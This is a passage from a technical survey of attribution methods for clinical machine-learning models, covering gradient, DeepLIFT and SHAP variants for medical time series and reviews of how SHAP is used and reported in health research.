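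Two axioms motivate the method. The first is that if the patient and the baseline differ in only one input and their predictions differ, that input must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom, as the lactate example shows. The second is that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey point out that several combinations of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, but that each combination fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Along a straight path from a healthy baseline to a patient in shock, lactate and blood pressure change in fixed proportion to each other, which need not happen in real patients.

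The baseline matters just as much. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models, and notes that most networks have some baseline at which the prediction is close to zero. Patient records have no obvious equivalent, because a heart rate of zero describes a dead patient. If the inputs are standardised, zero stands for the average patient, whose predicted risk may be far from zero. In the lactate example, moving the baseline from 1 to 3 mmol/L cuts lactate's attribution from 30 points to 10.

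GradientSHAP avoids the choice of a single baseline by using background data. The software draws a reference patient at random, picks a random point on the line between that patient and the one it is explaining, and calculates the gradient there. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two patients' values and averages the results over many draws:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

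This is the average of Integrated Gradients over the background patients. It equals marginal SHAP if the inputs do not interact in the model, but can differ if they do. The result varies a little from run to run because the software samples both the patients and the points.

### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT uses differences in activation instead of gradients. Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje described it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). It runs the network on the patient's data and on a reference input, records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two, and passes the difference in the output back through the layers. Each step backwards uses a multiplier, which is the contribution of a neuron's input divided by the difference in that input between the two runs. Multipliers from successive layers combine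 by a chain rule, much as gradients do.

The simplest way to get a multiplier is the Rescale rule. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, it divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in the sum that enters the neuron:

$$m=\frac{\sigma(z)-\sigma(\tilde z)}{z-\tilde z}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function, $z$ is the sum for the patient and $\tilde z$ is the sum for the reference. For the lactate curve, the rule gives 30 points divided by 5 mmol/L, or 6 points per mmol/L, the same as Integrated Gradients.

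The Rescale rule differs from the Shapley value when evidence conflicts. For example, a neuron might output the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The sum is zero for the reference. For the patient, high lactate adds 3 and a reassuring blood pressure subtracts 1, so the output is 2. Both the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients assign 3 to lactate and −1 to blood pressure. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If lactate is added first, it raises the output by 3 and blood pressure then lowers it by 1. If blood pressure is added first, the output stays at zero and lactate then raises it by 2. The Shapley values are therefore 2.5 for lactate and −0.5 for blood pressure.

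DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, gets this case right. It groups the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately and averages each group's effect over both orders of adding the groups. *ISeeU* (2019), which used DeepLIFT to explain predictions of death in intensive care, notes that RevealCancel thus computes Shapley values for the two groups, and that the chain rule carries approximate Shapley values back to the inputs. In the original tests on DNA sequences, RevealCancel found a relevant pattern that Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed. But using RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier results than using Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel in the later ones.

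Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP in the same paper as KernelSHAP. Deep SHAP computes SHAP values for small components of the network, where exact formulas exist, converts them into multipliers, and combines these using DeepLIFT's chain rule. The SHAP software repeats the calculation for many background patients and averages the results, so the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the background patients. The values for each component may be exact, but the combined result is an approximation, because multiplying the Shapley values of a network's parts does not generally give those of the whole network.

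DeepLIFT needs only one forward and one backward pass. Fan and colleagues note that, in exchange for this speed, it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, which Integrated Gradients rules out. The Rescale rule also covers only functions of a single sum. Recurrent networks and transformers, which are needed for clinical time series, multiply signals that both depend on the patient's data, so software needs further rules to handle them. In Fan and colleagues' tests, DeepLIFT sometimes did worse than random highlighting on models with attention.

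### Gradient-weighted attention

A transformer calculates attention weights, which set how much each part of the record draws on every other part. These weights show how much information flows but not whether it affected the prediction, although researchers have often presented them as an explanation. For example, the weight for a visit in March can be high even if later layers do not use the information from that visit.

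Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf corrected for this by weighting the attention maps with gradients. The common form of their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight and discards negative products. It then averages the rest over the network's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, and combines the layers to get one score for each position in the record. Fan and colleagues found the method about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients and at least as faithful in most of their comparisons.

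The scores carry less information than SHAP values. They do not add up to the prediction, and because the method discards negative products, it cannot show that a finding lowered the risk. If the network reads a whole visit as one position, the method gives one score for the visit and cannot separate lactate from blood pressure. The method also works only on networks with attention.

Attention also causes problems for ordinary gradients. The weights for each position must sum to one, so when one weight falls, others rise and may compensate. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can then understate the importance of the part of the record whose weight fell. A method called GIM changes how gradients pass through this step, but Fan and colleagues found no general advantage for it on patient records and suggest that it may need much larger transformers.

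### What counts as a player over time

Forty-eight hourly readings of 30 variables make 1,440 numbers. Backward passes can score all of them at once. To use a method that switches inputs on and off, such as KernelSHAP, an analyst must first choose the players, which are the inputs or groups of inputs that receive scores. This choice determines what the explanation can show.

| Player | Number of players | What the result cannot show |
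|---|---|---|
| One variable over all 48 hours | 30 | When the variable mattered |
| One hour across all 30 variables | 48 | Which variable mattered |
| One variable in a six-hour window | 240 | Changes within the six hours |
| One variable in one hour | 1,440 | Patterns that span several hours |

Six-hour windows cut the number of players to a sixth, but 240 players still form about $1.8\times10^{72}$ coalitions, so software has to sample them. Fewer players means fewer contributions to estimate from the same number of runs.

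Recurrent networks pose a separate problem because they carry a summary of earlier events, the hidden state, from one step to the next. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can freeze the hidden state and vary only the latest measurements, as one team did for a model that predicts death in intensive care, but the explanation then leaves out the patient's history. An analyst can also treat the hidden state as one extra feature, which gives the whole history a single attribution value. TimeSHAP instead varies the entire sequence, the only option of the three that can distinguish one past event from another.

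Neighbouring values are also strongly correlated. A patient with a heart rate of 120 at 04:00 will probably have a similar one at 05:00. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, point out that Shapley's rule splits the joint contribution of such values into many small ones. Suppose 12 hours of fast heart rate raise a patient's predicted risk by 12 points and one high lactate raises it by 5. If each hour is a separate player, each hour of heart rate gets about 1 point, so lactate ranks first. Marginal SHAP also creates histories that no patient has, such as a heart rate of 75 for a single hour between readings of 120.

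Filling gaps in irregularly sampled data adds players for values that nobody measured. Many networks need a value for every hour, but a laboratory might report a patient's lactate at 04:10 and not again until 11:30. If an analyst carries the 04:10 result forward, one blood sample becomes seven players. A coalition can then keep the copy for 06:00 and replace the copy for 05:00, although they are the same result. Nayebi and colleagues carried laboratory results forward in one dataset, used linear interpolation in another, and in a third relied on a network with its own way of filling gaps.

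Doctors tend to order lactate when they are worried about a patient, so a network can learn from whether the test was ordered as well as from its result. An explanation can show this only if it separates the two. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested explanations by deleting events from the record and, separately, by replacing their values with the median. Deleting a lactate test removes both the result and the sign that someone was worried, while replacing its value removes only the result. An analyst who reports only one of these cases cannot tell whether the prediction changed because of the result or because the test was ordered.

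### TimeSHAP

TimeSHAP applies KernelSHAP to the rows and columns of a record. To score variables, it switches each one on or off for the entire sequence. To score events, it switches off everything recorded at one time point. It replaces switched-off values with averages from the training data, so all coalitions share a single reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi call this approach Baseline Shapley.

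Long sequences have too many events for this to work well, so TimeSHAP first groups the old ones:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, leaving one group of older events and one of recent events.
2. Calculate the exact Shapley values of the two groups, which takes only four coalitions.
3. If the older group's value is smaller than a set tolerance, treat that group as one player from then on. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

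Bento and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects bank account takeovers, not on patients. The median sequence had about 139 events, so the 32,000 sampled coalitions were a tiny share of the total. With a tolerance of 0.025, grouping cut the median to 14 players and raised the share of sequences short enough for exact calculation from 10% to 58.3%. It also reduced the standard deviation of the event scores across ten runs from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, so the scores still varied between runs by about as much as their average size.

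TimeSHAP can also score single cells, meaning one variable at one event. It treats each cell where a high-scoring event and a high-scoring variable cross as a separate player, and merges the remaining cells into a few groups. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, a record with 60 events and 10 variables has 600 cells. After TimeSHAP merges the oldest 53 events and selects two events and three variables, 13 players remain: the six crossings, five groups that each hold the other cells of one selected event or variable, one group for the old events and one for everything else.

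The results show why earlier events should be scored separately. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's score. In one sequence, it contributed almost nothing, while an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48 of the total score of 0.84.

Nayebi and colleagues object that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest time steps matter least. It is designed around that assumption, but it merges older events into one player only if their combined score is within a set tolerance. If a decisive event happened early, such as a cardiac arrest on admission, any older group that contains it should exceed the tolerance, so the split moves to before that event. Every later event then stays a separate player, and most of the gain in speed is lost. The more serious risk is that opposing effects cancel out. If one early event raised the predicted risk by 20 points and another lowered it by 20,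 their group can score near zero, and TimeSHAP would merge two important events into one player that appears unimportant.

TimeSHAP explains one prediction per sequence, but hospital monitoring systems update their predictions continually. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive care patients by explaining the prediction at each time step from the data up to that point. A clinician may care more about why a risk score has just gone up, and *Delta-XAI* adapts 14 existing methods to explain such changes.

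### WindowSHAP

WindowSHAP treats each variable in each time window as a player, wherever the window lies in the sequence. Nayebi and colleagues proposed three ways to define the windows.

Stationary WindowSHAP cuts the record into windows of equal length. A pattern that crosses a boundary ends up in two players.

Sliding WindowSHAP moves one window along the record in overlapping steps. At each position, every variable has two players, one for the values inside the window and one for those outside it, so 62 variables give 124 players. An hour's score is the average over all the windows that contain it. Averaging softens the boundaries between windows, but because the scores come from many separate games, they may not add up to the prediction.

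Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with one window for the whole record and splits a window in half when its SHAP value exceeds a threshold. It stops when no window's value exceeds the threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of windows. Periods with little effect on the prediction therefore stay whole, while those with more effect are divided more finely. Opposite effects can also cancel out here, so a window may never be split if its first half lowers the predicted risk as much as its second half raises it. Nayebi and colleagues consider some cancellation useful, since tiny opposite scores in neighbouring hours are often noise.

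WindowSHAP calculates hourly scores by dividing a window's value equally among its hours. This preserves the total, but the even spread is a convention and doesn't show how much each hour contributed to the network's output. Long windows also get larger totals than short ones, so *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways of dividing a series into segments, adjusts each score for segment length.

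In records of patients with traumatic brain injury, 62 variables over 120 hours gave KernelSHAP 7,440 players, and it needed about 104 seconds and 90 GB of memory. Merging the hours in groups of ten cut the processing time by 80%.

Nayebi and colleagues also altered the values that each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's errors grew, using 50 samples from each of three datasets. WindowSHAP mostly matched or beat KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP. Its advantage was clearest in predicting dangerous pressure inside the skull, where altering its top-ranked values raised the errors more than twice as much as altering those chosen by the other methods, though the recordings came from only 25 patients. On the brain injury records, WindowSHAP did not differ significantly from TimeSHAP, and on a general intensive care dataset, KernelSHAP did slightly better on one of the two measures.

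The window settings need tuning, and Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold suits every patient. SHAP values add up to the prediction, so a threshold that gives useful detail for a high-risk patient may leave a low-risk patient's record undivided. Stationary windows also have the same length for every variable, although blood pressure can change within minutes and creatinine changes much more slowly.

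Dividing an ECG into segments of fixed length can cut a heartbeat in two, even when the length is well chosen. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the ventricles contract. Its method learns a small set of typical waveform shapes from training data, finds the parts of a recording that match them, and uses those parts as the players. When a part is missing from a coalition, the method replaces it with a straight line between its end points, because a sudden drop to zero or to the average would create a new feature in the signal. The method works on a single channel. It learns its shapes partly from the true labels, so they help to identify a diagnosis, but the network may not use them.

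### GroupSegment-SHAP

Time windows group the hours but leave every variable separate. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) instead defines each player as a group of related variables over a period in which they behave consistently.

The software forms the groups from the training data. It measures how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other, using a statistic that also detects curved relationships, and then clusters the variables. It does this once and uses the same groups for every patient.

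The software divides each individual record into periods separately for each group of variables, so the boundaries can differ between groups. It tries every possible split and compares the distribution of values before and after it. If the difference is larger than shuffled data would likely produce, the software accepts the split and searches the two parts in the same way. When a player is missing, the software replaces all its values with the averages of the background data.

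Kim and Park applied this to a network that classifies 10-second, 12-lead ECGs as normal or abnormal. The software paired neighbouring chest leads (V2 with V3, V4 with V5) and limb leads (II with aVR, III with aVF), and left the other four leads unpaired. These pairs make sense because neighbouring chest electrodes record similar signals and the limb leads can be calculated from one another.

Kim and Park then deleted the highest-scoring parts of each recording step by step and measured how much the network's errors grew. GroupSegment-SHAP scored 0.171, compared with 0.132 for the next-best method and 0.087 for WindowSHAP. The network was right only 75.7% of the time. In artificial data with known answers, GroupSegment-SHAP recovered the relevant cells 24.4% better than the next-best method. However, Kim and Park built those answers out of groups and segments, and they note that this may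 favour their design.

The explanation does not show which lead in a pair mattered. This is acceptable when two leads carry nearly the same signal, since any ranking between them could be due to chance. It is less acceptable for a group such as heart rate and blood pressure, which doctors treat differently. Another weakness is that the groups are fixed, although the relationships between variables can change. For example, once a ventilator sets a patient's breathing rate, the rate no longer follows the patient's condition as it did before. Kim and Park tested a version that regroups the variables within each period, using artificial data in which the relationships changed halfway. It recovered the relevant cells only 2.5% better and took 1.7 times as long.

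### DynSHAP

TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP and GroupSegment-SHAP all fill in missing values without regard to the known ones. Anokhina and colleagues tried conditioning on the known values in DynSHAP, which they designed for networks that use a patient's visits so far to predict the chance of surviving to each of several future dates.

DynSHAP divides the record into time bins of equal length and averages each variable's measurements within a bin. It treats each variable in each bin as a separate player and computes that player's SHAP value for each future date. A bilirubin result could therefore lower predicted survival slightly at one year and more at five.

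The marginal version fills missing pairs with the values of background patients at the corresponding visits. The conditional version, Temporal DynSHAP, works forwards through the record:

1. For the first bin, draw any missing values from the background data.
2. For each later bin, predict each missing value from all the variables in the previous bin, using a linear regression fitted to the background data.
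3. Add random noise of the size that the regression left unexplained, and move on to the next bin.
4. Run the network on the completed record, and average its predictions over many such draws.

The filled-in histories are smoother than marginal ones, but the method assumes relationships are linear and reach back only one bin. It also works only forward in time, so a known value in one bin does not affect the value filled in for the previous bin.

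To test the method, Anokhina and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients with irregular visits and four variables: a biomarker that changed slowly from visit to visit, a treatment that began partway through for some patients, a fixed risk factor, and a variable with no effect. They trained two networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit, on these data. Because they knew the true distributions, they could use them instead of the fitted regressions to calculate reference SHAP values. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) against that reference.

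| Source of the SHAP values | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional sampling | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise, as a control | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Conditional sampling halved the error for DySurv but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random noise on this measure. It had a lower mean absolute error than the noise (0.0131 compared with 0.0195), which suggests that a few large errors caused much of the poor result. The reference values are themselves conditional SHAP values, which should favour conditional sampling, so its failure on one of the two networks is a serious concern.

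Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear relationships in the data. But they calculated the reference values for the same network, so this does not fully explain the gap. Another possibility is that Dynamic-DeepHit reacts more strongly to small errors in the filled-in values. In a simpler check, using a linear model with independent inputs, the marginal versions matched the exact answer almost perfectly, while the conditional version had an error of 0.0498, perhaps because its regressions found relationships that did not exist.

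Anokhina and colleagues used both versions to explain predictions for patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, using real data from a trial with 312 participants. Both versions gave high scores to albumin, bilirubin and signs of fluid retention, as doctors would expect. For Dynamic-DeepHit, however, the marginal version put nearly all the weight on the last visit, while the conditional version gave more weight to earlier visits.

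Anokhina and colleagues warn that marginal sampling may over-credit the most recent data. But Dynamic-DeepHit may in fact depend mostly on the last visit, because its final layers receive the last measurement directly as well as a summary of the patient's history. Even then, conditional sampling would credit earlier visits, because an earlier bilirubin result helps to predict the latest one. The same problem arises with creatinine and urea. The marginal result is better for checking whether the network uses a patient's history, provided that unrealistic histories have not distorted it.

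DynSHAP is less suited to showing the effect of absent tests. Anokhina and colleagues redefine the missingness property so that a variable with no measurement in a bin gets a SHAP value of zero there. But Dynamic-DeepHit also receives a flag for missing measurements, and if the absence of a test changes the prediction, DynSHAP cannot attribute that change to the missing test. Recorded data can still reflect doctors' behaviour. In a second dataset, a code for medical observation raised the predicted risk of multiple sclerosis. Anokhina and colleagues note that the code does not cause the disease but marks patients who seek medical help more often.

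### Rivals to SHAP for time series

Some methods do not use Shapley's rule. FIT, which Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues published in 2020, scores an observation by how far it shifts the network's predicted probabilities. A new blood pressure reading gets a high score if it explains most of the change from one prediction to the next. Because the score is based on a measure of distance between distributions, it shows the size of a shift but not whether the risk rose or fell.

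An observation can also have a delayed effect on predictions. For example, a drug given at noon may change them only in the evening. WinIT (2023) accounts for such delays by removing a feature and adding up the effects on predictions over a window of time. The user has to choose the length of the window, and the sum leaves out any later effects.

Dynamask (2021) learns a mask for each patient that sets how much of the original value to keep in each cell. It adjusts the mask until the retained cells are enough to preserve the prediction, and it favours masks that change smoothly over time. Smooth masks are easier to read, but they can blur a single abnormal result into the hours around it. Each new patient also requires a new optimisation. None of the three methods produces contributions that add up to the prediction.

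Yeo and colleagues criticize all these methods, including SHAP, on broader grounds. A heat map of cells shows which numbers mattered, but doctors think in terms of conditions, such as shock or respiratory failure, that involve several variables over time. Yeo and colleagues propose looking for such concepts inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal signals from a dictionary of patterns, with only a few patterns active at a time.

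Each of the 1,280 entries in the dictionary has a short list of variables and up to four stretches of time in which it is active. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the original network's signals without changing the network. A separate component then learns which entries are enough to reproduce the network's prediction for a given patient. A language model names each entry using the records of patients in whom the entry is most active. Entries linked to high mortality included shock requiring drugs to support blood pressure. Because all patients share the dictionary, an analyst can look up the same concept in different people, which cell scores do not allow.

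Yeo and colleagues tested their method on five network designs, using two intensive care databases and three prediction tasks. They removed the events that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the prediction. Their method caused the largest change for four of the five designs. On a basic transformer, the average change was 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the best competing method and 0.009 for TimeSHAP. On the fifth design, STraTS, the change was 0.016, compared with 0.071 for the best competing method. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the way STraTS mixes information from different variables, which prevents the autoencoder from distinguishing them.

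The dictionary is itself a model of the network, so it can misrepresent the network. Each dictionary is specific to one network, and retraining produces a somewhat different dictionary. Matched entries from two full training runs shared 77% of their variables. The method also works only on records of a fixed length, which was 48 hours in these tests. Removing the stretches of time from the design hardly affected how well the method identified important events, but removing the short lists of variables lowered its score by 58% to 75%. Including a concept's timing therefore adds little to the explanation's measured faithfulness, though it makes the explanation easier to read.

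The names call for similar caution. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 names as plausible, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. When the clinicians compared written explanations, most of their majority votes on reasoning about concepts favored the dictionary over Integrated Gradients, but the two nearly tied on faithfulness. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names, the dictionary's explanations were no longer clearly better than a list of high-scoring cells.

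## Surveys of the literature: where SHAP is used and how it is reported

Published clinical studies mostly apply SHAP to boosted trees and random forests trained on tabular data, although TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP and similar methods were designed for sequences. The evidence for this comes from literature reviews, whose figures depend heavily on which studies the reviewers included.

### How often studies use SHAP

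Caterson and colleagues searched PubMed, MEDLINE and Embase up to 27 June 2023 for machine-learning studies of tabular health records. They included only studies that used a post hoc explanation method that works for any type of model. They screened 3,220 publications and kept 76, of which 63 (83%) used SHAP. Researchers tried extreme gradient boosting, a popular form of boosted trees, in 51 of the 76 studies. They tried random forests, which average many trees trained on random samples of the data, in 50.

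The smaller counts in this review are less reliable. Caterson and colleagues give three different totals (8, 11 and 15) for partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

They also left out studies of images, genetic data, free text and sensor recordings, and studies whose only explanation method was specific to one type of model. A study that explained a recurrent network only with attention would not have qualified. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how often researchers use SHAP to explain deep learning.

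SHAP spread quickly. Caterson and colleagues compare their results with those of Payrovnaziri and colleagues, who reviewed work from 2009 to 2019 and found only five studies that used post hoc methods of this general kind. None of the five used SHAP, which dates from 2017.

Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) cover time series in an older survey, *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*. They searched four publishers' libraries and the Scopus database for papers from 2017 to 2021. They excluded images, free text, graph data and models that can be understood without further explanation, but accepted networks with built-in attention. Of the 71 papers they found, more than 90% came from the last two years of that period.

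SHAP and LIME were the most common methods in that survey's tabular studies. For time series, researchers mostly used attention in recurrent networks and gradient-based heat maps in convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a signal. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar division in rehabilitation research, where gradient maps are used to explain networks that process the sensor signal over time, and TreeSHAP is used to explain tree models trained on measurements from muscle and motion sensors.

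Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed 44 prediction studies from across all fields, published in highly ranked journals between 2017 and 2023. SHAP appeared in 35 of them. Nineteen of those used it with extreme gradient boosting, and only one used it with a long short-term memory network, a common type of recurrent network. They also remark that few studies explain time-series models. This is weak evidence about clinical forecasting, because the remark is about business data, such as stock prices and the energy use of buildings, and only eight of the 44 studies concern healthcare.

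### Why the shares differ so much

The reviewers searched for explanation methods, so these reviews include only studies that explained their models. The findings differ in reviews that select studies by disease or type of data.

*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 169 studies published since 2021, found through a Scopus search on 3 August 2026. The review included any study that used machine learning to detect chronic kidney disease or predict its course, whether or not it explained the model. Only 16 studies reported an explicit explanation method. Seven of these used SHAP, including two that also used LIME.

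The share of studies that report an explanation is far higher in intensive care. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed models that predict death and other outcomes in adults with sepsis. Their search ran to April 2026 and also did not require an explanation, but 64 of the 75 studies reported one. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026), a review of diet, exercise and similar data, found a share in between, with 22 of 65 studies reporting an explanation.

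| Review | Selected for explanation? | Studies that explained their model |
|---|---|---|
| Di Martino and Delmastro | Yes | 71 of 71 |
| Caterson and colleagues | Yes | 76 of 76 |
| Hettikankanamage and colleagues | Yes | 44 of 44 |
| Mazza and colleagues (sepsis) | No | 64 of 75 |
| *Healthy Lifestyle Data* | No | 22 of 65 |
| Suleiman and colleagues (kidney disease) | No | 16 of 169 |

Study selection explains the difference between the first three rows and the rest, but not the gap between sepsis and kidney disease. Reuse of a public dataset of 400 cases, often just to compare algorithms, does not seem to explain that gap either. In the lists that Suleiman and colleagues published, 8 of the 60 kidney studies that reused the dataset explained their model, compared with 8 of the other 109.

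How the reviews counted explanation methods may matter more. Suleiman and colleagues counted only explicit explanation methods and recorded "not reported" for anything a paper did not state. Yet 34 of the studies they reviewed used logistic regression, which a reader can interpret without any extra method. Neither review tests this explanation, and research habits may simply differ between the two fields.

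When researchers explain a model, they usually choose SHAP. They used it in 63 of 76 studies in Caterson and colleagues' review, 35 of 44 in Hettikankanamage and colleagues' and 21 of 22 in the lifestyle review. Kidney research is the exception, where 7 of 16 studies used it.

The kidney review is one of the few that report how often deep-learning studies use SHAP. Of the 87 studies that used neural networks, only one used SHAP. That study also used a random forest, so its SHAP values may not describe the network.

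### What researchers do with SHAP

SHAP is most often used to rank predictors. In the lifestyle review, studies mostly presented SHAP values as bar charts or summary plots. They showed between 6 and 50 features, most often 20.

Caterson and colleagues found explanations of single patients in only 30 of the 63 studies that used SHAP, although SHAP is known as a local method. Eight studies used dependence plots to show how two features interact. Researchers almost always explained only their final model, and just two studies in the whole review used an explanation method to compare how different models reached their predictions.

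Some researchers use SHAP rankings to shorten a model's list of inputs. Di Martino and Delmastro describe a model by Beebe-Wang and colleagues that predicts dementia within three years from cognitive tests. Beebe-Wang's group used SHAP to identify a few tests that a clinic could complete in a single visit of under 20 minutes. A model based on those tests was about as accurate as one that used the full set, which took 98 minutes.

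SHAP is also used on models that are already easy to interpret. Researchers in Wuxi, China, developed a score that estimates the risk of death within 28 days for patients with sepsis and acute kidney injury who have started dialysis or a similar treatment. They trained it on 1,112 patients from a US database, compared logistic regression with ten machine-learning models, and proposed a logistic regression with 19 variables. Its area under the curve was 0.839 in 477 other patients from the same database and 0.817 in 213 patients from their own hospital.

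A logistic regression can be interpreted without SHAP, but SHAP puts all the variables on one scale. Because SHAP values are additive, the researchers could also total them by organ system. The kidneys, the circulation and overall severity of illness contributed most.

They also reported a strong interaction between the kidneys and the circulation, found with TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP only explains tree models, so this result presumably describes one of the competing models and not the score itself.

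SOFA, an established severity score, grades the failure of several organ systems, and the same team used SHAP to give these grades different weights. Although the ranking of organ systems was convincing, the area under the curve rose only from 0.636 to 0.648, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

### Using SHAP to improve a Cox model of falls

Yan (2026) used SHAP to design a readable model instead of explaining a complex one after the fact. The model is a Cox regression, a standard method for predicting when an event will happen, in which each predictor multiplies the patient's risk by a fixed factor. A Cox model misses curved relationships and interactions unless someone adds terms for them by hand.

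The data came from 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or a related injury within a year. The method has four steps:

1. Train a random survival forest, a set of trees that predicts the time to an event, on the candidate features.
2. Explain the forest with SHAP.
3. Turn the SHAP values into suggestions about which features to drop, which need a curve and which pairs interact.
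4. Fit a Cox model that follows the suggestions, and test it on the fifth of patients held back from training.

The procedure dropped 15 of the 59 candidate features, eight of them classes of medication and seven of them other illnesses. It suggested curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area. It also suggested that the effect of age depends on stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and the use of loop diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid).

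The new model had a C-index of 0.719, compared with 0.715 for the original Cox model. The C-index is the probability that, of two comparable patients, the one who falls sooner has the higher predicted risk. The difference of 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means only four more correctly ordered pairs per thousand. The new model was also only slightly simpler, with 70 parameters instead of 73.

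SHAP helped more when Yan started from all 409 available features. The ordinary Cox model then had 423 parameters and reached 0.713, slightly worse than with 59 features. After excluding 304 features and adding four curves and two interactions, the new model reached 0.722 with 129 parameters. Its predicted risks were also more realistic, with the calibration slope improving from 0.846 to 0.952. This slope is 1 for an ideal model and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

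This use of SHAP is easier to check than an explanation at the bedside. If SHAP's suggestions are poor, the researchers will see the Cox model predict worse on new patients. Clinicians can read the final model without SHAP. But the main results come from a single region, so they don't show how well the falls model would work elsewhere.

### What papers leave out

Of the studies using SHAP or LIME that Caterson and colleagues reviewed, only one reported the settings its researchers had chosen by rule of thumb. For KernelSHAP, these settings include which patients to use as the background and how many coalitions to sample. The omission matters less for TreeSHAP, which has no sampling error, but its values still depend on the version of the algorithm.

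Robustness checks were also rare. Several studies ranked features both by SHAP and by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values among patients increases a model's errors. The two rankings often differed, but the researchers seldom commented on the difference. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them closer to the truth, so a feature that ranks high on SHAP but low on permutation importance may be adding noise.

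One study took the similarity of its SHAP and LIME explanations as a sign of stability. But the two methods are closely related and could share the same errors. Di Martino and Delmastro describe a more demanding check by Ward and colleagues, who predicted acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in people over 65 in Western Australia. Ward's team added columns of random numbers to the data, which should always rank last in importance. An older measure of importance, based on how trees choose their splits, ranked some of the random columns as relevant. Any team can easily run this test.

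Many authors also read more into SHAP than it can support. Caterson and colleagues found that most of the studies presented explanation methods as an aid to causal reasoning, especially for covid-19, which doctors then knew little about. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (2026), a review of models for a severe form of gallbladder inflammation, discusses a more recent study by Ma and colleagues, in which SHAP ranked low potassium or sodium in the blood highly. Of the patients with the severe form, 87.7% had low potassium or sodium, compared with 48.1% of the others. The review warns against presenting low levels as a newly discovered risk factor. Severe illness or its treatment might itself lower potassium and sodium.

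Clinical validation is the largest gap. In some of the studies that Di Martino and Delmastro surveyed, researchers compared explanations with the medical literature or asked experts about them. These checks test whether an explanation matches what clinicians expect (plausibility), but not whether it matches what the model uses (faithfulness). Researchers also tend to report only the leading relationships that agree with current knowledge. Di Martino and Delmastro point out that those that disagree are the most likely to expose a biased model.

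Six of the seven SHAP studies in kidney research explained models that detect disease the patient already has, and five of the seven used the same 400-case dataset. Doctors diagnose kidney disease largely from creatinine and measures derived from it. If a model receives creatinine as an input, a plausible explanation can be almost guaranteed, because a high SHAP value for creatinine partly reflects how the disease is defined.

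None of the kidney studies that used an explanation method thoroughly validated its explanations with clinicians. Two other kidney studies compared their models with clinicians' judgement but used no explanation method. Hettikankanamage and colleagues found no formal test with users in any of the 44 studies they reviewed. Separate reviews cover experiments with clinicians, but teams that publish new models rarely run such experiments.

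Studies now report explanations more often than some basic tests of the model. In the sepsis review, 64 of 75 studies reported an explanation, but only 38 checked calibration (whether predicted risks match observed ones), 27 tested the model on data from elsewhere, and three evaluated it prospectively. A SHAP plot can describe a model accurately even if the model's predictions are wrong at another hospital.

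### What reporting standards ask for

The TRIPOD+AI guideline, which Collins and colleagues published in April 2024, has a 27-item checklist and a 13-item checklist for abstracts. It covers both regression and machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version that focused on regression. Under the guideline, researchers should give a complete and accurate account of why they did the study, what they did and what they found. TRIPOD+AI is for reporting, while a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, is for assessing the quality of the methods and the risk of bias.

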